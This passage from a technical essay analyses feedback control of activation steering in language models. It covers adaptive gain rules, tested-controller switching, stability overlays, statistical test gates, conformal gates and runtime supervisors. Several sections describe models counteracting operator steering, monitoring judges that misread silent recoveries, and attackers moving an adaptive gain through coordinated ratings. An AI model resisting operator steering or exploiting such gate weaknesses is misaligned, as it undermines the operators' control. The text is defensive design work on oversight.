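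Why the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the text after a natural recovery scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for a continuation of ordinary on-topic text of the same length and 8.7 for a reply with no on-topic opening. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from other internal mechanisms involved in the recovery.

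### A controller that pushes back

McKenzie and colleagues held the steering strength constant during each reply, so we can only infer how a feedback controller would affect a resisting model. The simplest kind of resistance would be harmless. If the model cancelled half of every push, the controller would double the push and reach its setpoint.

The recoveries they observed are less convenient because they are sudden, occur in only a few replies and depend on the steering strength. Successful recoveries were most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Stronger steering made the text repetitive and recoveries rarer. A controller that kept increasing the strength could therefore overcome the resistance by damaging the text.

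Suppose a controller holds a reading at its target of 2 with a push of 4, and at every token it adds half the current error to the push. The model then starts to counteract the steering, and the reading falls to 0.5 and stays there. The error is now 1.5, so the push grows by 0.75 per token. If the text breaks down at a push of 8, the controller passes that point at the sixth token. The broken text might repeat words about the steered topic and bring the reading back to 2, which would make the damage look like a successful correction. A cap below 8 would prevent the breakdown, but the push would stay at the cap, with the error uncorrected, for as long as the model counteracted the steering.

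A self-adjusting loop could also carry the effect into later conversations. In the scalar example, a deviation of 1 lasting one time unit raises the gain by 1. If 3.8% of replies contained a recovery with such a deviation, and the higher gain did not shorten these recoveries, the gain would rise from 2 past the earlier lag limit of 16.2 after 15 recoveries, or about 400 replies. The higher gain would also apply to the other 96% of replies, in which the model did not resist.

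These figures could greatly overstate resistance for the traits that operators usually want to steer. McKenzie and colleagues chose features unrelated to the question and left out abstract ones because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. Politeness is abstract and does not conflict with answering the question, so steering towards it may provoke little resistance. McKenzie and colleagues list steering for safety-relevant behaviour, such as honesty, as an open question.

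However, their count includes only recoveries that the model announced. They tried a second judge to detect silent recoveries, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of only 3.3 to replies that the judge had rated 8 or higher out of 10 for recovery. A controller that relied on such a judge to detect resistance would often respond to recoveries that had not happened.

Resistance also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 31.7% of replies, up from 7.4%, and successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Adding a similar line to a product's system prompt, even for reasons unrelated to steering, would change how the model responds to steering, and a gain tuned beforehand might no longer suit it.

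## Bounding a self-updating alignment loop

Dead zones, leakage and projection are part of the update rule, so they rely on the same measurements as the update. If the probe is wrong, or the model begins to counteract the steering, they may hold the gain at a bad value. Operators can add limits outside the update rule: a cap on how far a setting may move, a test that each new setting must pass, and a separate program that can reject a setting.

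### When an accurate model misleads

Many adaptive controllers build a model of the plant from recent data and then choose a gain that suits the model. Brian Anderson pointed out that such a model may be accurate only under the controller that was running when the data was collected. He illustrated this with two plants that behave almost alike at a gain of 1 and very differently at a gain of 100.

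A pair with this property is easy to construct. Plant A has a single lag with a time constant of 1, and plant B has two further lags of 0.03:

A = 1/(s + 1), B = 1/[(s + 1)(0.03s + 1)²].

Suppose the push is the gain times the error, the gain is 1, and the setpoint jumps from 0 to 1. The outputs of A and B both rise to 0.5 and never differ by more than about 0.05 on the way. With noisy data, an engineer could reasonably use A as the model for either plant. At a gain of 100, A settles about 50 times faster than at a gain of 1. B is unstable at any gain above about 71, and at 100 its swings double in size every 0.28 time units.

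We can infer that a model's response to weak steering is a poor guide to its response to much stronger steering. Changing the strength also changes the text the model reads next, so we can't use old logs to tell what would have happened at the new strength.

### Small changes

The simplest remedy is to change the gain a little at a time and measure the loop again after each change. If the engineer raises the gain by 20% per step, plant B's deviations start to oscillate well before the loop fails. By the time the gain reaches 50, after about 21 steps, each oscillation is only 37% smaller than the one before. Plant A doesn't oscillate at any gain, so the engineer can tell the two apart and stop raising the gain.

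Small steps give less protection if the steered model's behavior changes abruptly. The recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues observed in steered models were sudden, and an operator slowly raising the steering strength might see nothing unusual until a recovery began.

### Switching among tested controllers

A supervisor can instead choose from a short list of controllers that engineers have tested. *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, by Wang, Paul and colleagues, describes switching rules that need no model of the plant. These rules never make the loop unstable, provided that at least one controller on the list stabilises the plant.

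Their approach belongs to a method called unfalsified control, which uses recorded data to judge controllers that are not running. For each candidate, the software asks which setpoint signal would have produced the recorded pushes and outputs if that candidate had been in charge. For a controller with gain C, the answer is

r̃ = u/C + y,

where u is the recorded push and y the recorded output. The software then computes a cost,

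(|u|² + |r̃ − y|²) / (|r̃|² + α),

where the bars measure the total size of a signal so far and α is a positive constant. It keeps the highest value the cost has reached for each candidate, and it switches when another candidate's cost is clearly lower than that of the controller in use.

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, show how this can go wrong on the plant from the scalar example, where a deviation grows by itself and any gain above 1 stops it. Their list has two gains, 2 and 0.5, and the loop starts with 2, which stabilises it. For a setpoint of sin t, leaving out α and the start-up period, the cost is 5 for the gain of 2 and 2 for the gain of 0.5. The software therefore switches to 0.5, which destabilises the loop, and the mistake becomes detectable only after the switch, when the signals grow.

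In their simulation, the software could switch gains every 5 seconds, and the bad gain stayed connected for 5 seconds. When the software could switch every second, it connected the bad gain twice, for 7 seconds in all. With the 5-second interval and a starting deviation of 10, the bad gain stayed connected for 20 seconds and the push passed 7,400. The loop eventually settled on the gain of 2, as the theory guarantees, but no single limit on the damage holds for every starting point. Eventual stability is a weak guarantee for a steering loop, because a few minutes of bad output can reach many users.

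### A separate judge of stability

Rosa, Shamma and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, divide the work between two programs. Any adaptive law proposes controllers for good performance. The overlay runs each proposal for a set period, measures the size of the plant's inputs and outputs, with older values counting less, and disqualifies the controller unless

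size at the end ≤ γ × size at the start + l.

Here γ is below 1, and l allows for disturbances.

They tested the overlay on the MIT counterexample, using the constant command and small disturbance that make the adaptive law drift into instability. With the overlay and the settings restricted to a grid between −50 and 50, the loop reached a stabilising controller after two switches and stayed stable for the rest of the 2,000-second run.

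A short test period can disqualify good controllers before they have had time to work, but a longer one keeps bad controllers connected for longer. Rosa and colleagues warn that the transients may be too large for practical use if the plant diverges quickly.

### When no setting works

All these guarantees assume that some candidate works. If every controller fails its test, the overlay readmits them all, with a longer period and a larger allowance l. That makes sense for a machine that has to keep running, but in a steering loop with an unreachable goal, the overlay would cycle through bad settings indefinitely.

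The loop in which the push corrupts the probe is such a case, because at η = 1 no gain is high enough. The software should then stop adapting and report that no approved setting reaches the goal. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in a robot planner. A model inspects each plan before the robot acts, and after three failed inspections the system requests help from a person.

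### A worked design

These limits can be combined in one steering loop. The numbers below are illustrative and come from the scalar example with two lags of 0.1, which is stable for gains between 1 and 16.2. Nobody has tested this design on a language model.

1. The base controller is frozen, with a gain of 4. It still works if the model responds a quarter as strongly as expected, or four times as strongly.
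2. The adaptive part is a single factor that multiplies the base gain. The steering vector, the probe and the setpoint stay fixed. Each update changes the factor by at most 2% of its last reviewed value, and the total change between reviews is at most 10%.
3. Updates happen once a week, so each batch of data covers a full weekly cycle of use and late ratings have time to arrive.
4. The software skips the update if the week's data are uninformative, for example because the push hardly varied.
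5. Every proposed update goes through a trial on held-out prompts, with the steering loop running.
6. If the trial fails, or if live monitoring finds oscillation or a push stuck at its cap, the software returns to the last approved factor. The frozen base controller remains available in case that fails too.

The factor needs at least five weeks to reach its 10% limit, even if every update is full-size and in the same direction. Smaller updates, or updates that reverse each other, could continue for much longer without anyone reviewing the factor. A person should therefore review it after every five updates, whatever their size.

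The gain can also rise gradually through the reviews. If each reviewer compares the factor only with the last approved value and accepts a 10% rise, 15 reviews over 75 weeks multiply the gain by 4.2, to 16.7, which is past the stability limit. An outer limit measured from the original setting prevents this. Engineers used a range of 0.5 to 2 in the early Space Launch System design, which would keep the gain here between 2 and 8.

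The trial has to include the loop because a fixed set of prompts and replies cannot show an oscillation. It should also run the candidate at twice its proposed gain. A loop with a proposed gain of 15 might pass at that setting with almost no margin, but when the gain is doubled, any candidate with a proposed gain above 8.1 would fail.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a similar gate for updates to language models. It sorts test items by risk, sets a threshold for each category and activates a fallback when results cross it. Separate thresholds would matter for steering, because better average politeness could otherwise hide worse answers to dangerous requests.

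### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the trial consists of 300 conversations and the update passes only if none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

If an update goes through 300 test trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because an update with a rate of 1% or more would pass that test less than 5% of the time. A 1% rate may still be far too high, since it would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

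The calculation requires independent trials that resemble real use. Running 30 prompts ten times each makes the averages steadier but does not produce 300 independent trials, because the ten runs share whatever is unusual about their prompt. The result also applies only to the system as tested. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which statistical guarantees survive when a model's inference settings differ from those used in calibration. A cautious operator would repeat the trials after any change to the model, the sampling settings or the system prompt.

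### Why repeated testing weakens the bound

A 4.9% chance of approving a bad update accumulates over repeated updates. If the loop proposes 20 updates that each have a failure rate of exactly 1%, and each is tested on 300 fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

The standard correction divides the 5% allowance among the tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.25% and needs 597 trials without a failure instead of 299. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example for a model that may decline to answer. Showing with 90% confidence that at most 10% of its submitted answers are wrong takes 44 submitted answers without an error if there are ten possible cutoffs, and 22 if there is only one.

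If the number of updates is unknown, the allowance can shrink with each update so that the total never exceeds 5%. For example, update j can have an allowance of 0.05 × 6/(π²j²). The number of clean trials needed then grows slowly, from 348 for the first update to 1,127 for the fiftieth.

Another solution, used in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), is to run the tests in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Every test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can't approve any bad candidate without first approving the earliest bad one in the sequence, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. A steering loop could likewise freeze at its first rejected update until a person restarts it. However, good updates also fail sometimes. If every update had a true failure rate of 0.1%, 26% of them would fail a 300-conversation trial, and the loop would stop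 after about four updates on average.

None of these corrections makes it safe to reuse the same prompts. Once the tuner has received the list of prompts that a rejected update failed, its next proposal can improve on those prompts without improving elsewhere. Each trial needs new prompts, or at least prompts whose results never reach the tuner.

### A long-run guarantee without a model of the plant

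Online conformal methods offer another kind of guarantee. They keep the long-run rate of mistakes near a target by adjusting a threshold after every observed mistake, without having to model the system being controlled. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for prediction ranges that should contain the true value a set share of the time.

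The same rule can control a gate on a model's answers. Suppose a classifier gives each answer a risk score between 0 and 1, and the software withholds any answer that scores above a threshold q. A miss is a harmful answer that gets through. After each answer,

q ← q − η(miss − α),

where miss is 1 or 0, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0495 and any other outcome raises it by 0.0005. One miss in every 100 answers leaves the threshold where it was.

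The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that

number of misses = αT + (starting q − final q)/η

after T answers. If q falls below 0, the software withholds everything and no further miss can occur, so q never falls below −0.05. Starting from 0.5, the number of misses is therefore at most 0.01T + 11. This holds for any sequence of users, topics or attacks, and even if the risk score is useless, in which case the gate withholds nearly everything.

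The rule is integral control applied to the error rate, and it works because setting the threshold to one end of its range makes a miss impossible. No steering strength rules out a miss, since raising it far enough breaks the text without ensuring that it is harmless. The guarantee therefore applies to a gate that can withhold answers but not to a steering gain. The software also needs feedback on whether each released answer was a miss, which may take days to arrive or never come.

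*Green SARC* (2026), which concerns limits on the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, uses real conversations to measure the benefit of an adaptive threshold. A threshold calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases when applied to long ones, above the 90% target, so it rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version brought coverage back to 90.0%.

### What the average can hide

The bound allows 12 misses in the first 100 answers, 12 times the target. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) also objects that a long-run guarantee may permit an omission before the resources to correct it are available.

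Misses can also cluster later on. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the target is 1%. A gate that withholds every answer on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth meets the target exactly, even though 10% of the answers on the tenth day are harmful. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove more generally that prediction sets can achieve perfect long-run coverage even if each one contains either everything or nothing. They recommend adding up the size of the gap between actual and target coverage at each moment, so that overshoots and undershoots cannot cancel.

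Their own method divides time into rounds, each longer than the last. It keeps the threshold fixed within a round and re-estimates it from that round's data at the end. During each round it also looks back over windows of different lengths, and it starts again with short rounds when

|misses − expected misses| / √(window length)

exceeds a limit. The windows have to vary because a bad week and an unusually good one can cancel over a fortnight. Their guarantee assumes independent data, though, and a steering loop's data are not independent if users respond to what the model wrote.

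Holding the error rate very close to its target can cause trouble. With a 10% target, a perfect threshold averages 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 30. The conformal rule with a constant step of 0.05 must keep the count within 21 of the target. A perfect threshold would break that limit nearly half the time, so the rule has to move away from the right threshold to offset chance variation.

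In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) find that the constraint does not increase the rate at which errors accumulate if the permitted deviation in the count grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases. If the permitted deviation grows more slowly, every method must have less accurate coverage from moment to moment. An operator who wants steady behaviour should therefore not require a long-run average more exact than random variation allows.

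### A limit that holds at every moment

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses models that keep learning during use. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures in the first week would breach the contract even if the yearly average stayed below 5%. The limit applies only to released answers, whereas the conformal gate counts withheld answers as successes.

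The method tests each possible threshold with a running score E, which starts at 1. With a 5% limit on the failure rate and a bet of size λ, a released answer that passes the check multiplies E by 1 + 0.05λ, and one that fails multiplies it by 1 − 0.95λ. Withheld answers leave E unchanged. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, E does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The software can therefore check E after every answer without weakening this guarantee.

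This freedom requires more data. With λ = 0.5, E reaches 20 after 122 consecutive passes, while a single test planned in advance needs 59. One failure cancels the gain from 26 passes. Khosravi and Huo test 15 thresholds at once, which raises the requirement to 252 passes. Their published formula gives a more conservative λ, about 0.055 after a perfect record, so the first certificate would take roughly 2,240 passes.

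They compared ten methods on specialist question sets, reordered data and five models that were still training. Only their method stayed within the error limit in every setting while still releasing answers. The guarantee assumes bounded drift and allows the observed error rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. It covers only what the automatic check can detect, and such a check works much better for dosage rules than for politeness or honesty.

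### Gubernaut and other runtime supervisors

Some supervisors watch a conversation and change the model's instructions instead of its activations. In Gubernaut, a small model rates the intensity and emotional tone of each input, and ordinary code measures repetition. A fixed-rule controller receives only these three numbers. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, gives its main rule as

P = intensity × max(0, −tone)

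arousal ← arousal + gP − d, kept within limits,

where g and d are constants. Persistent hostility raises the arousal value, and it falls again when the hostility ends. High arousal makes the software tell the model to answer the evidence and not the emotion, and lowers the randomness of its replies. Because the controller reads no text, a user cannot insert instructions into it, although the model that writes the reply remains exposed.

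Sharma tested four leading models and had all four judge the results. Supervised replies were calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and judge, significantly so in 13. On a five-point scale of reactivity, the average improvement ranged from 1.48 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm.

The results support supervision in general more strongly than they support feedback. The controller mainly reads the user's messages, which followed a fixed script in the tests, so it reacted more to the disturbance than to the model's behaviour. Because of the fixed script, the tests also could not show a runaway in which the model and user provoke each other. Sharma presents the rise and fall of arousal as the clearest sign of a closed loop, but under the equation, arousal falls after hostility ends even if the instructions have no effect on the model.

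In a practice run, a software error left out the emotional tone, so P was always zero and hostility never triggered the controller, yet the supervised version still passed. Sharma attributes this to the calm default instructions and lower randomness. A comparison with a fixed instruction to stay calm would show how much the controller adds, but Sharma had not yet run one.

Sharma revised Gubernaut by hand instead of using an adaptive rule. The first version treated an emotional apology as a continued attack, so Sharma added the tone reading and tested the change on new wording. The controller then settled, but the model's replies remained defensive. An instruction to start afresh fixed the replies, but it also took effect during attacks until Sharma restricted it. Each revision changed one mechanism and was tested against pass criteria set beforehand, but the sequence still produced a new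 fault.

### Whether to adapt at all

A robust fixed controller with scheduled revisions avoids drift, bursting and most of the testing burden. In the worked design, the frozen gain of 4 tolerates a sixteenfold range in the strength of the model's response. Adaptation is useful only if that strength moves outside the range between revisions, or if the fixed controller's remaining error is too large. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) uses a fixed controller that intervenes token by token to keep output in a required format, with thresholds tuned beforehand on held-out data.

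The case for letting a steering system update itself is that users and attacks change in ways designers cannot list. Wu and colleagues argue that no fixed set of safety rules covers every situation a robot will meet, so their planner adds rules as it runs, once a reviewing model approves them. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues for RiskGate, an adaptive supervisor for AI agents, on the grounds that rule-based filters do not track how behaviour is changing and so are vulnerable to risks that grow slowly.

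The worked design needs five weeks to raise its gain by 10%, which may suit a gradual shift in users but is far too slow to counter a new jailbreak. Faster updates would bring back the stability problems and give more influence to attackers, who could use coordinated ratings or staged conversations to push the setting in a direction they chose. With the 2% cap, such a campaign could move the gain only slightly before the next trial. Against sudden attacks, switching to a stricter setting that has already passed its tests is quicker and safer than learning a new one.

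The fixed controller is the better starting point for most steering loops. An operator can run the adaptive rule alongside it without applying the results, and record the gain the rule would have set. If that gain stays within the fixed controller's margin from one revision to the next, the operator has little reason to connect the adaptive rule. If the gain moves steadily outside the margin, and independent checks of the text show that the fixed controller is losing accuracy, the operator has good reason to let a capped version of the rule adjust the gain. A rising gain alone is not enough, because drift would produce the same record.
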